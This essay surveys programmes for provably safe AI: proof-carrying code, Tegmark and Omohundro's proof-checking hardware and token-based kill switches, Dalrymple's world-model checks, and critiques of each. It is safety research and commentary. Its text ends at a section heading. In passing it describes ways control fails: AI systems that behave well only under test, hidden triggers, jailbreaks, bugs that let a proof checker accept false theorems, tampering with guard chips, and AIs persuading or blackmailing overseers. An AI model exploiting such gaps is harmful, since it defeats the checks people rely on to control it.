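# Provably safe AI: the programmes of Tegmark and Omohundro, Davidad, and others

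## What a proof of safety is and why some researchers want one

Provably safe AI is a family of research programmes that aim to prove mathematically that an AI system cannot cause certain kinds of harm. The method comes from software engineering, where some programmers have been proving small programs correct since the 1960s. The new ambition is to apply it to machines more intelligent than the people who use them.

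In 2023, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote a plan for computers that run only software with a proof attached. Omohundro had argued for the idea for more than a decade. David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", designed a system that checks an AI's plans against a mathematical model of the world, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency built a funding programme on the design. Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, wants to build an AI that only makes predictions and use it to veto risky actions. All four co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). A group of cryptographers has since founded an institute with a related aim.

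### Testing a valve controller, and proving something about it

For example, a small program might control the inlet valve of a gas tank in which the pressure must never pass 900. Once a second, the program reads two whole numbers, the pressure p in the tank and the opening r that an operator requests, and opens the valve by some amount v. If p + r is at most 900, then v is r; otherwise, v is 900 − p.

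A tester would feed the program pairs of numbers and check the outputs. If each input is a 16-bit number, from 0 to 65,535, there are about 4.3 billion pairs, and at a million tests a second the tester could try them all in 72 minutes. Testing every one of a finite set of inputs amounts to a proof, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. But a third 16-bit input would increase the time to nine years, and a fourth to more than half a million years.

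The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. He calculated that trying all 2^54 multiplications would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box.

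For the valve, that reasoning is short. Suppose the pressure starts at or below 900. If p + r is at most 900, the program sets v = r, so p + v is also at most 900. If p + r is more than 900, the program sets v = 900 − p, so p + v is exactly 900. These two cases cover all the billions of pairs, and they would still cover every pair if the inputs were a thousand digits long.

The argument holds only if the machine adds perfectly, but a processor that keeps only 16 bits of a sum goes back to zero after 65,535. With p = 600 and r = 65,000, it computes 64 instead of 65,600. Since 64 is less than 900, the valve opens by 65,000. A tester could try every pressure up to 900 with every request up to 60,000, a total of 54 million tests, without seeing a failure.

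Dijkstra had often heard people question proofs on these grounds, and he answered that a proof should state the properties of arithmetic it relies on. Once the valve proof accounts for wrap-around, its first case fails, because a small computed sum no longer implies a small true sum. The failed step reveals the bug, which can be fixed by comparing r with 900 − p, a subtraction that cannot wrap as long as p is at most 900.

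### The parts of a safety claim

A claim of this sort starts with a system, here the program, and a formal specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do:

for every p from 0 to 900 and every r from 0 to 65,535, p + v ≤ 900.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that the system, as modelled, meets the specification in every case. But the tank's owner cares about the tank, and this specification covers only a program's numerical inputs and outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that getting from outputs to outcomes requires a world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings on which the system acts. For the tank, one inequality is enough: the pressure one second from now is at most p + v. If the pressure starts at or below 900, the specification and the inequality together imply that it stays there for the next second.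 The same argument then applies to each following second, which makes this a proof by induction. The remaining parts are the proof itself and a proof checker, a small program that confirms each step of a proof without having to find it.

A specification covers only what it states. A controller that never opened the valve would meet the specification above. Leo de Moura (2026), chief architect of Lean, a proof assistant (software for writing proofs and checking them by machine), gives a real example in *Lean*. An AI system rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at every compression level, for every input smaller than 1,024³ bytes. The theorem does not cover larger files or how long the program takes.

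Often nobody knows exactly what a real program has to do, and by 1970 people were already citing this as a reason why proofs were impractical. *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (Dijkstra, 1970) replies that the objection confuses "exact" with "complete", since programmers can state a few requirements exactly while leaving others open. This helps the case for safety proofs a good deal, because one can specify that a machine shuts down on command without first defining everything that people value. It helps less with a requirement such as "never give harmful advice". Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a robust version of this requirement would need a very detailed world model, and that people disagree about whether borderline cases count as harm.

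The world model can also be wrong. Suppose the sun warms the tank until the pressure reaches 950 with the valve shut, which the inequality ruled out. The repaired program now computes 900 − 950, which wraps round to 65,486, so it grants the operator almost any request even though the tank is already over its limit. Every line of the proof is still valid. In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, Omohundro (2013) wrote, "Theorems are only as good as the models they are based on". He expected the problem to be worse with an AI that had a motive to break its constraints, since it would try to reach states in which the model is wrong. Cryptographers know the problem well. Omohundro cites an attack in which one virtual machine extracted a secret key from another on the same computer through traces in a shared memory cache, a channel outside the formal model that was supposed to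 keep the two apart.

Physical systems can also fail by chance, as when a cosmic ray flips a bit of memory, so a proof about them can at best limit the probability of failure. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With one-second steps and an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is about 92% for a day and about 7% for thirty days.

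They also argue that any strategy for making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least requires writing them down. That seems right, and other people can then challenge those assumptions, but writing them down doesn't show whether ε is a millionth or a tenth.

### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. A prover has to find the statements, while a checker only has to confirm that each one follows. With ten plausible choices at each of fifty steps, there are 10^50 candidate proofs to search but only fifty lines to check. Real provers search much more efficiently than this, but finding a proof is still harder than checking one. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, compares finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking one to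 confirming that an object already in hand is a needle. He notes that a checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, takes only 350 lines of Python.

The programmes depend on this imbalance. The checker looks only at the steps of a proof, so it doesn't matter who or what produced them. An AI that nobody trusts can supply a program and a proof, both far too long for a person to read, and the person can run the checker to decide whether to accept them. Researchers use the term "proof certificate" for such a proof, or for any other compact evidence that is much easier to check than to find. Proof assistants can also store the whole low-level proof so that someone else's program can check it later, a policy known as the de Bruijn criterion. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes this policy as one of the established answers to the worry that proof assistants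 themselves have bugs.

*Logic for Safety* (Omohundro 2015) argues that two famous theorems about the limits of logic and computation need not prevent engineers from proving programs safe. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for ordinary arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt. Omohundro calls these cases abstruse constructions that engineers never want to use. He argues that any decent programmer has a reason for thinking a program will work, and that if the reason is correct, a computer can check it. This is a good argument for programs that people wrote deliberately, but a weaker one for neural networks, because they are produced by training and nobody has such a reason ready to write down.

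People still have to trust everything that must be right for the proof to mean what they take it to mean, including the specification, the world model, the checker and the hardware. Together these are called the trusted base. Omohundro warns of an old trick described by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, in which a compiler plants a back door in the programs it translates. Their source code stays clean, so a correct proof about the source code would miss the back door. Omohundro proposes starting from checkers short enough for people to verify by hand and building up trust from there.

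Checkers fail too, as Lean's did twice in July 2026. Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. Patrick Hulin, with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug that let malicious code make the kernel accept any theorem, including false ones, according to the release notes for Lean (2026). That bug mattered little, because code able to exploit it already had more direct ways to cheat. A worse bug, which Ramana Kumar had discovered, followed six days later. It worked even against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources. An independent checker called nanoda did not have the same bug, but Kumar demonstrated that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, according to the Lean (2026) notes on the later release.

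The developers fixed both kernel bugs and promised to invest in more independent checkers. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) presents a checker for Lean written in Lean and proves parts of it correct. That work uncovered another bug. The trusted base is small, and people are making it more reliable. But an AI with a reason to cheat would look for this kind of flaw, and AI has already helped to find one.

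### Necula's proof-carrying code

In the late 1990s, George Necula, then at Carnegie Mellon University, based an engineering method on the gap between finding a proof and checking one. He considered a computer that receives a program from a stranger. A cryptographic signature can show who wrote the program but not that it is safe, because even trusted people can make mistakes or act maliciously. In the method described in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the receiving computer's owner publishes a safety policy that sets out what a program may do and under which conditions. The sender attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy.

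The receiving computer derives a single logical formula, called the verification condition, from the program's instructions. If the formula is true, the program follows the rules. A checker simple enough to fit on a couple of pages confirms that the attached proof proves this formula. After that, the program can run any number of times at full speed with no further checks. If someone tampers with the code or the proof on the way, the check usually fails, and if it still passes, the altered program is safe as well.

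In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) had already tried the method on packet filters, small programs that run inside an operating system and select the network messages an application needs. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took one to three milliseconds. Because the filters were hand-tuned machine code and needed no interpreter to keep them safe, they ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in the usual interpreted language.

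These proofs showed only that a filter would stay within the memory it was allowed to access. The safety policy did not cover whether the filter picked out the right messages. Producing the proofs was the hard part, and Necula thought his direct approach was unlikely to scale to programs of realistic size. He had more hope for compilers that generate a proof while they translate a program. In a later textbook chapter, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula reported that one version of the system had handled very large programs, with a safety policy for the Java language of about 150 proof rules.

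### Why a more intelligent adversary raises the stakes

Developers mostly judge AI systems by testing them and by red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour before release. This finds real faults, but Dalrymple and colleagues object that it gives no measure of the faults that remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Somebody can also plant a trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect, and a system that recognises a test could behave well only during the test.

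Tests can be used to estimate how often a system will fail if future conditions resemble those of the test. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once in a million miles, provided the roads and the other drivers stay the same. An adversary deliberately creates conditions that the tests didn't cover. No ordinary operator would request a valve opening of 65,000, but somebody who wanted to burst the tank would search for such a number. A more intelligent adversary would search better than the testers did.

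The main reason for wanting proof is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible, as Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems*. The mathematics is beyond dispute, but an adversary can still exploit other weaknesses, such as a harm that the specification omits or an error in the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues also use bridges as a comparison. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for understanding what one builds, but a weaker one for machine-checked proof, because engineers made bridges safe without it.

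Omohundro had arrived at most of this years earlier. The slides of *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011) list properties to prove about an AI program, including that it uses only specified resources, shuts down reliably in specified conditions, and improves itself only in specified ways. He explained why he chose these in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), where he argued that roughly rational systems will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and copy themselves, whatever their designers intended, unless the designers take great care.

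He proposed proceeding in stages. People would first build tightly limited systems with proofs of safety, then use those systems to design more powerful successors and construct the safety proofs for them. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013) compares this approach to the wooden form that holds up a stone arch until the arch can stand by itself. He thought the hardware of the day could probably support high confidence in systems that only compute. For systems that act freely in the physical world, he expected that people would probably need help from intelligent machines even to define what "safe" should mean.

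## Tegmark and Omohundro's plan: machines that run only proved software

An AI's computations can hurt people only when they lead to actions in the world, and most dangerous actions need a machine. An AI would need a DNA synthesiser to make a new virus, a drone to attack from the air, and chips to run at all. In September 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed building these machines so that each one acts only after checking that the action complies with a formal specification.

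One reason Tegmark and Omohundro put the checks into hardware is that training a model to behave well doesn't help much once people who want it to behave badly have their own copy. Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, and within a week somebody had leaked its weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network. An anonymous hacker altered another open model into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. A chip that runs only approved programs would still constrain a leaked or altered copy.

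### Five terms, from chip to constitution

"Provably compliant system" is the broadest of the plan's five terms and means any system that provably meets certain formal specifications. Such a system can be hardware, software, a social institution or a mixture of these. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples of provably compliant hardware are a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key, a plane that will not fly into buildings, and a graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI) that runs only proved programs. They keep Necula's term "proof-carrying code" for software that outputs, on demand, a proof that it meets its specification, but they want the proofs to cover far more than safe use of memory.

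A provable contract is secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before it allows an action. The name comes from smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out a transaction once coded conditions are met. The hardware might check a proof attached to a program, a digital signature, or a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A provable meta-contract is secure hardware that controls how people create and change other contracts. It could contain voting rules, or a requirement that every contract obey local law. At the top level, Tegmark and Omohundro imagine something like a constitution that encodes basic human values.

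Suppose a company wants to run a new AI program on a GPU in its data centre. The provable contract in the GPU runs a proof checker on the proof supplied with the program, and the program starts only if that proof establishes that it meets the GPU's full specification. If the company finds the specification too strict, it can't loosen it on its own. A meta-contract governs changes, and might require signatures from two-thirds of a licensing board.

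People would write the specifications with help from AI, and AI could write the programs and the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that most of this software would not be neural networks, because they thought the inner workings of neural networks were too messy to verify. AI would therefore have to turn what a network had learned into ordinary code, as Tegmark's later projects try to do.

This requirement would complicate training new networks, because training means running a network many times before anyone has proved anything about it. If every powerful GPU ran only proved software, developers could train a network only with a proof that the unfinished network couldn't affect anything outside the training run. That proof would have to cover every route by which information can leave a data centre.

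Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan to drug regulation. A company has to convince the US Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe before selling it, and an AI company would have to show that its program met standards that society had agreed on. The law would oblige every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in the check, so enforcement would be automatic. They would protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then GPUs, chip factories and their supply chains. As an example of very poor existing protection, they note that the code guarding US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000 for 15 years.

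### An attack with a check at every stage

To show how the parts would work together, Tegmark and Omohundro use a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. A terrorist group asks an AI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make it, releases it from drones over a crowded area, and then uses AI accounts on social media to spread its message. At least one check would apply at every stage, but some of the rules behind these checks are much harder to write down than others.

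| What the terrorists do | The check that would stop them | What its rule has to express |
|---|---|---|
| Ask an AI to design the virus | The design AI produces only designs that are provably safe for humans | What harms a human body |
| Run that AI in a data centre | GPUs run only certified programs, and factories sell only GPUs with this check | Which certificates count |
| Have a laboratory make the DNA | The synthesis machine works only with a proof of safety | What harms a human body, or which sequences somebody has approved |
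| Release the virus from drones | Drones fly only with a proof of safety | How the drone, its load and its surroundings behave |
| Spread propaganda through bots | Accounts need proof that a human runs them | What counts as human, and how to stop people renting out their identities |

The attack fails if the check on the synthesis machine holds, even if the AI is malicious and every other check is flawed. This redundancy is the plan's most attractive feature, and it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the AI. But although a rule about certificates can be written in one line, nobody knows how to write the rule about human bodies.

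### Expiry dates, fences and a kill switch

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposed uses for AI chips mostly need rules of the easy kind. "Mortal" AI would have a built-in expiry date, after which compliant hardware with a trusted clock would no longer run it. "Geofenced" AI would run only in permitted places, and the hardware would check its location with a satellite-positioning module. "Throttled" AI, an idea they credit to the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. A regulator could issue tokens to a project it had approved, which would pass them to its chips.

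If the tokens expire quickly, the throttle becomes a kill switch. The specification is short:

the chip computes at time t only if it holds a token with a valid signature from the issuer and an expiry time later than t.

If each token lasts an hour, every chip stops within an hour after the regulator stops issuing them. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to laboratory bacteria that need a rare chemical and so die if they escape.

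The specification doesn't mention the AI's goals, its intelligence or the outside world, so engineers could plausibly prove that a chip's circuits meet it. The chip's owner would still have to trust the clock, the issuer's secret key and the physical chip. A geographic limit based on satellite positioning is weaker, because a nearby transmitter can imitate the satellites' signals. Attackers would also have reason to target the issuer, since they could keep any AI running by stealing its key, or shut down every hospital and bank that depended on the chips by blocking its messages. None of these rules limits what an AI does during an hour for which it has a token.

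### Does a missing proof mean an exploitable flaw?

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AI. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which is a different result from his incompleteness theorem. Under this theorem, a statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying a set of axioms (the statements from which a proof starts) can be proved from those axioms. So if no proof of safety exists, some structure satisfies all the axioms and contains a violation. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that, since computers have only finitely many states, there must be a way to violate the property. A sufficiently powerful AI may find it, and a malicious one will exploit it.

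For a finite, completely described machine, the conclusion is correct and doesn't need Gödel. One can list every state the machine can reach. If the list contains a harmful state, the path to that state is the flaw. Otherwise, the list is a proof that the machine is safe.

Real machines don't come with complete descriptions, though, and the violation may exist only in the description. The faulty valve program, which opens the valve too far when an operator requests 65,000, has no safety proof if the axioms allow every request up to 65,535. But if the operator's dial physically stops at 1,000, the sum never wraps round and the tank is safe. An AI that studied the description would find the flaw but couldn't exploit it without getting round the dial. The missing proof is a good reason to check the dial more closely, but it doesn't show that anyone can burst the tank.

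A proof may also exist but be far too long to find. A device with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8,192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits, so nobody will ever list them all. A shortcut often exists, like the two-case argument for the valve, but the completeness theorem doesn't guarantee one. When a search for a proof fails, the system may be unsafe, or it may be safe but have no proof short enough to be usable.

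A flaw can exist and still be infeasible to find. This is the most damaging gap in the argument, because the plan itself depends on such flaws. Its tokens and certificates need digital signatures. A signature is a string of perhaps 512 bits that anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can easily compute. Every message has some valid string, so an attacker who guessed it would get through. The claim that nobody can produce a forged signature is therefore false in the sense the argument uses, and cannot be proved. Forgers fail because there are too many strings to try and no shortcut is fast enough.

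For a good signature scheme, cryptographers can prove that anyone who could forge signatures efficiently could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. Nobody has proved that any such problem is hard, and a proof would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

In a 2024 forum discussion, Omohundro acknowledged that cryptographers assume, as an extra axiom, that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. If this is false, he said, many proved systems might not be secure. He called the assumptions behind public-key cryptography, the kind used for signatures, "much dicier", and said that several of them fail against quantum computers. Some cryptography needs no unproved assumptions, but he described it as less convenient.

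Banks and governments rely on the same assumptions, so the plan's reliance on them is hardly a reason to abandon it. But it does undercut the claim that only provable impossibility can hold back an intelligent adversary. In 2025 Omohundro made the more modest claim that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. This is a claim about how engineers build things, and the security holes that people keep finding in ordinary software support it. It makes proof a very good precaution, but not necessarily the only one.

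Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that without explicit proofs, people would have to rely on beliefs and evidence, both of which an adversary can manipulate. They ask how much of the world's annual output of $105 trillion it would be worth spending to avoid that. But people also need evidence to decide whether the axioms describe the actual machine. Proof reduces the amount of evidence an adversary can attack, and could reduce it greatly in a well-designed system.

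### Rice's theorem

Some critics think the whole project is logically impossible. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no procedure can always tell whether a program is dangerous. For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P in isolation and launches a missile if P finishes. Anyone who could always tell whether the second program is dangerous could always tell whether P halts, which Turing proved impossible. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligent AI will stay contained.

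In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, which is perfectly predictable. Engineers have also proved that an entire operating system was correctly implemented. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, but not proofs about particular ones. Matthew Fox (2024), a physicist at the University of Colorado, built a formal account of traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral, and found that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has such a trait.

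Omohundro answers that engineers would design systems to be easy to verify. If nobody can predict how long a search will take, the programmer can add a time limit and a safe fallback, which gives the program a provable bound on its running time. A chip that follows his plan runs only programs that come with a valid proof, so it never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is dangerous. It blocks all others, including many harmless ones. The missile program would stay blocked unless somebody proved that P runs forever. This fully answers the objection, but it also means blocking some useful software.

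More recently, Robin Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reported that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete. NP-complete problems are thought to be very hard to solve in the worst case, but every correct "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. The result therefore suggests that proofs may be hard to find, but it is no obstacle to checking them. Young also argues that there are fundamental limits on specifying correct behaviour, which is a more serious difficulty for the plan, and proposes physical constraints in hardware as a backstop.

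### Dickson's objection: proofs are about symbols

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) accepts that proofs about programs work but doubts that they will extend to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify that the landing software would not fail because of bugs in its own code. A short circuit or a defective transistor could still have ended the mission. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

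Dickson also points out that a proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a lot of money even in a world without AI. If such proofs were remotely practical, some company would already be selling them.

Omohundro argued in reply in the comments that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, and that each engineering discipline has precise models that rest on it. Another commenter objected that engineers' approximations are local and rely on experiments at every level, and that a saboteur could follow all of today's design rules and still make a bridge collapse. Omohundro agreed that current practice probably wouldn't withstand powerful AI adversaries, and proposed a proof that covers every attack available to a specified class of adversary.

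But somebody has to specify the class correctly, and one of Omohundro's examples shows how hard that is. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain memory cells over and over until bits in neighbouring cells flip, which can expose secret keys. This can't happen in the digital model that programmers use. He wants a formal model of the electrical effect, and AI that rewrites programs so that they provably avoid the bad patterns of access. This would probably work against Rowhammer, but it would not have worked before somebody discovered the attack unless the designers had already chosen to model the electrical layer.

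The discussion also covered the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit it, killing six people. Omohundro asked why nobody had designed the ship and the bridge to prevent this. A commenter asked how anyone could prove that a ship will not lose power, since a circuit diagram doesn't represent failures and a model at the level of basic physics would be impossibly large. Omohundro answered, "In general, we can't prevent physical failures," but said designers could bound the probability of failures, limit the damage and make failures harder for an attacker to trigger. This aim is sensible but much weaker than what Tegmark had promised in a talk on the plan, where "provable" meant that the laws of physics would make the harm impossible.

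The sharpest dispute was about DNA. Dickson argued that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of a single, artificially minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to simulate a body would be missing too. Researchers at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that resolution would take more than a million petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made the same objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and estimated that such proofs would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

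Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never meant this. A biosafety board would decide which sequences are safe and sign them, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else:

for every sequence s, the machine makes s only if it holds the board's valid signature on s.

One commenter accused Dickson of attacking a straw man for the same reason. The accusation is only partly fair, because the 2023 paper describes a design AI that produces only what is "provably safe for humans". The later version is much more practical, and in it a committee judges the biology, which is no longer part of the proof. The committee would also have to consider whether somebody could order several approved fragments and join them into something dangerous.

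The two sides also disagreed about how much AI would help. In 2024 Omohundro relayed a prediction that AI systems would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, and they have since gone well beyond that. Dickson had already granted that AI would probably get good at proofs. On this view, the hard part is building the models and collecting the data, and AI could do that only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Better provers have made the DNA machine's signature check easier to verify, but they haven't produced a model of the human body.

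### Specifying harm

A signed list works when somebody can write it, but for many harms nobody can, even when the whole environment is digital. One commenter imagined a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database on the internet and happens to set off an unknown bug there. To prove that a program will never do this, the prover would need a description of every other system the program might reach, including all their undiscovered bugs. Another commenter asked for something much simpler, a mathematical definition of which images contain a dog. The best definition anyone has is a trained neural network, which is what the proof was supposed to replace.

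Dickson uses misinformation as an example. A genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody presents it out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know whether a given answer will end up in a private email or a political speech. It isn't clear whose mind the developer would have to model.

Omohundro thinks that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. Every program could come with proofs that it doesn't read outside its own memory, leak private information or run forever. For dangerous equipment, he expects the first specifications to be digital versions of rules that people already follow, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's rules for biohazard laboratories. He has also said that he focuses on making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI, which is a narrower and more believable goal than making the AI itself safe.

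The plan is enough only if every route to catastrophe passes through a machine whose rule people can state. Launching a missile or making a virus in a commercial synthesiser requires such a machine, but persuading people doesn't. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that AIs may persuade, bribe or blackmail the small groups of people who control dangerous systems today. A biosafety board faces the same danger, because an AI that can't forge the board's signature can still try to persuade the board to sign.

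### Tampering, and a guard beside the chip

Even a perfect specification doesn't help if the physical machine differs from the one in the proof. Dickson asks how a buyer could know, without taking a synthesiser apart, that it has no back door or manufacturing defect. A person who uses a chatbot over the internet has even less evidence, since nothing ties the proof they received to the computer that answers them. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical machines will need intensive and continuous inspections. Omohundro hopes to automate much of this inspection, with signed records of how a factory made each part and what happened to it afterwards.

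Tegmark and Omohundro had listed most of these difficulties as open problems in 2023. They describe an attack in which somebody hides a tiny capacitor in a chip. Each time the chip runs a certain rare instruction, the capacitor gains a little charge, and when it has enough, it opens a back door. They want hardware whose structure is easy to inspect, and groups of sensors that check one another, since an attacker could alter the picture from a single camera. They also want networks of contracts that keep working when an attacker breaks some of them. John von Neumann showed how to build reliable machines from parts that fail at random, but an attacker can choose which parts fail together.

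Above all, Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs about tamper detection. A protected device might measure temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields, and erase its secret keys if a reading looked wrong. Products such as Apple's Secure Enclave already keep keys in a separate part of the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro go much further by asking for a proof that the device would detect every physically possible attack. They also note that an attacker who only wants to cause disruption can deliberately set off a device that destroys itself.

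*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design that comes fairly close to a provable contract for AI chips. A second chip, the guarantee processor, sits next to the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. It can encrypt and authenticate data from the AI chip, so the owner can prove facts about a computation without revealing everything about it. Its firmware can also enforce rules on what the AI chip does. If somebody tampers with the enclosure, the device wipes its secrets, including the key it uses to sign claims.

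Wiping the key stops a stolen chip from producing credible claims, but the chip can still compute. The design includes an option for the device to disable the AI chip permanently by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. A kill switch like the one Tegmark and Omohundro describe would need this option or something similar, because otherwise a thief could open the enclosure, lose the key and keep using the chip without tokens.

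*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study commissioned by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, surveys ways to build such a device. The options range from new chips with the guard built in, through additions to existing hardware, to changes in firmware or software alone. One option reuses the controller that connects a computer to its network. These engineering designs make the 2023 plan much more concrete. But the enclosure protects the chip only against tampering that it detects, and neither design comes with a proof that all tampering will be detected, which the plan requires.

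### Worldwide adoption

The plan protects people only from AIs that run on compliant hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global industry standard that every provider of powerful hardware would have a legal duty to meet. Chips already sold would not meet it, and a government that wanted an advantage could let its own factories ignore it. One commenter said that a rogue AI could build its own infrastructure underground or off the planet. Omohundro answered that this problem was "potentially huge". The designs he thinks would guarantee peace need every AI to operate under a single proved infrastructure, and he considers the period before that infrastructure is in place the most dangerous. He suggested that sensors which provably reveal nothing except a treaty violation might persuade rival countries to accept monitoring, though he said he didn't yet understand the dynamics very well.

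Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified tools but thinks a world that relied on them instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Omohundro replied in 2025 that a powerful AI could still solve any problem people gave it, as long as it was given a formal specification and returned a proof with its solution. This is convincing for designing a circuit, but much less so for running a company or treating a patient, where people often can't say precisely what a good result would be.

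In the same reply he admitted that the hardware problem was getting harder. If dangerous AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, governments could regulate them, but he thought recent results suggested that small models on mobile phones might soon be able to cause harm. He has kept making the case since. In February 2026 the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, a monthly online series, listed a recording of his talk *Provable AI Safety* (2026).

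*Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) describes a version of the plan that can start without worldwide adoption. A "formally safe zone" grows as people replace insecure systems one by one, leaving a rogue AI fewer things to attack. GPUs that run only constrained models come later. The early steps help whoever takes them. A hospital with verified software is safer even if no other hospital has it. But a synthesiser that makes only approved DNA protects the public only if terrorists can't buy one without the check, and Omohundro notes that many suppliers sell unrestricted machines for a few thousand dollars.

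## Tegmark's verified-code projects: from benchmarks to Signal

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would need an enormous amount of software with proofs attached. Very little exists, because writing a proof by hand usually takes far more work than writing the program. Tegmark's later projects are attempts to get AI to write the proofs.

In a 2025 talk, Tegmark proposed that developers stop deploying their most powerful neural networks and instead use them to learn new algorithms. Developers would then extract what the networks had learned as ordinary code, prove that the code meets a formal specification, and deploy only the code. Tegmark said that if Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the method as code, and then verify it, rather than put him on board to steer.

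Somebody would still have to contain the network while it learned and wrote the code, but afterwards people would deal only with a fixed program.

### How much of a network's knowledge can become code?

People recognise faces and ride bicycles without being able to write a program for either. Neural networks also do many things that nobody knows how to write as ordinary code. If most of an AI's usefulness comes from such abilities, deploying only extracted code would lose most of it.

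Tegmark conjectures that the fraction of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. He points out that cats can't code at all, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. He expects an AI close to superintelligence to be very good at analysing its own knowledge and exporting it as provably safe code.

Two species are too few to establish a trend. A better test would use a series of increasingly capable models and a wide range of tasks that each model can do directly. For each task, the model would try to write a program that does it equally well without a neural network. The conjecture predicts that the proportion of successes rises from one model to the next. It would be less plausible if models learned to judge photographs or persuade people faster than they learned to turn such skills into code.

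The proportion can fall even while the amount of extracted code grows. Suppose one model has 100 skills and can export 30 of them, and its successor has 1,000 and can export 200. The share has dropped from 30% to 20%. So better scores at writing verified programs don't by themselves support the conjecture.

### Extracting programs from very small networks

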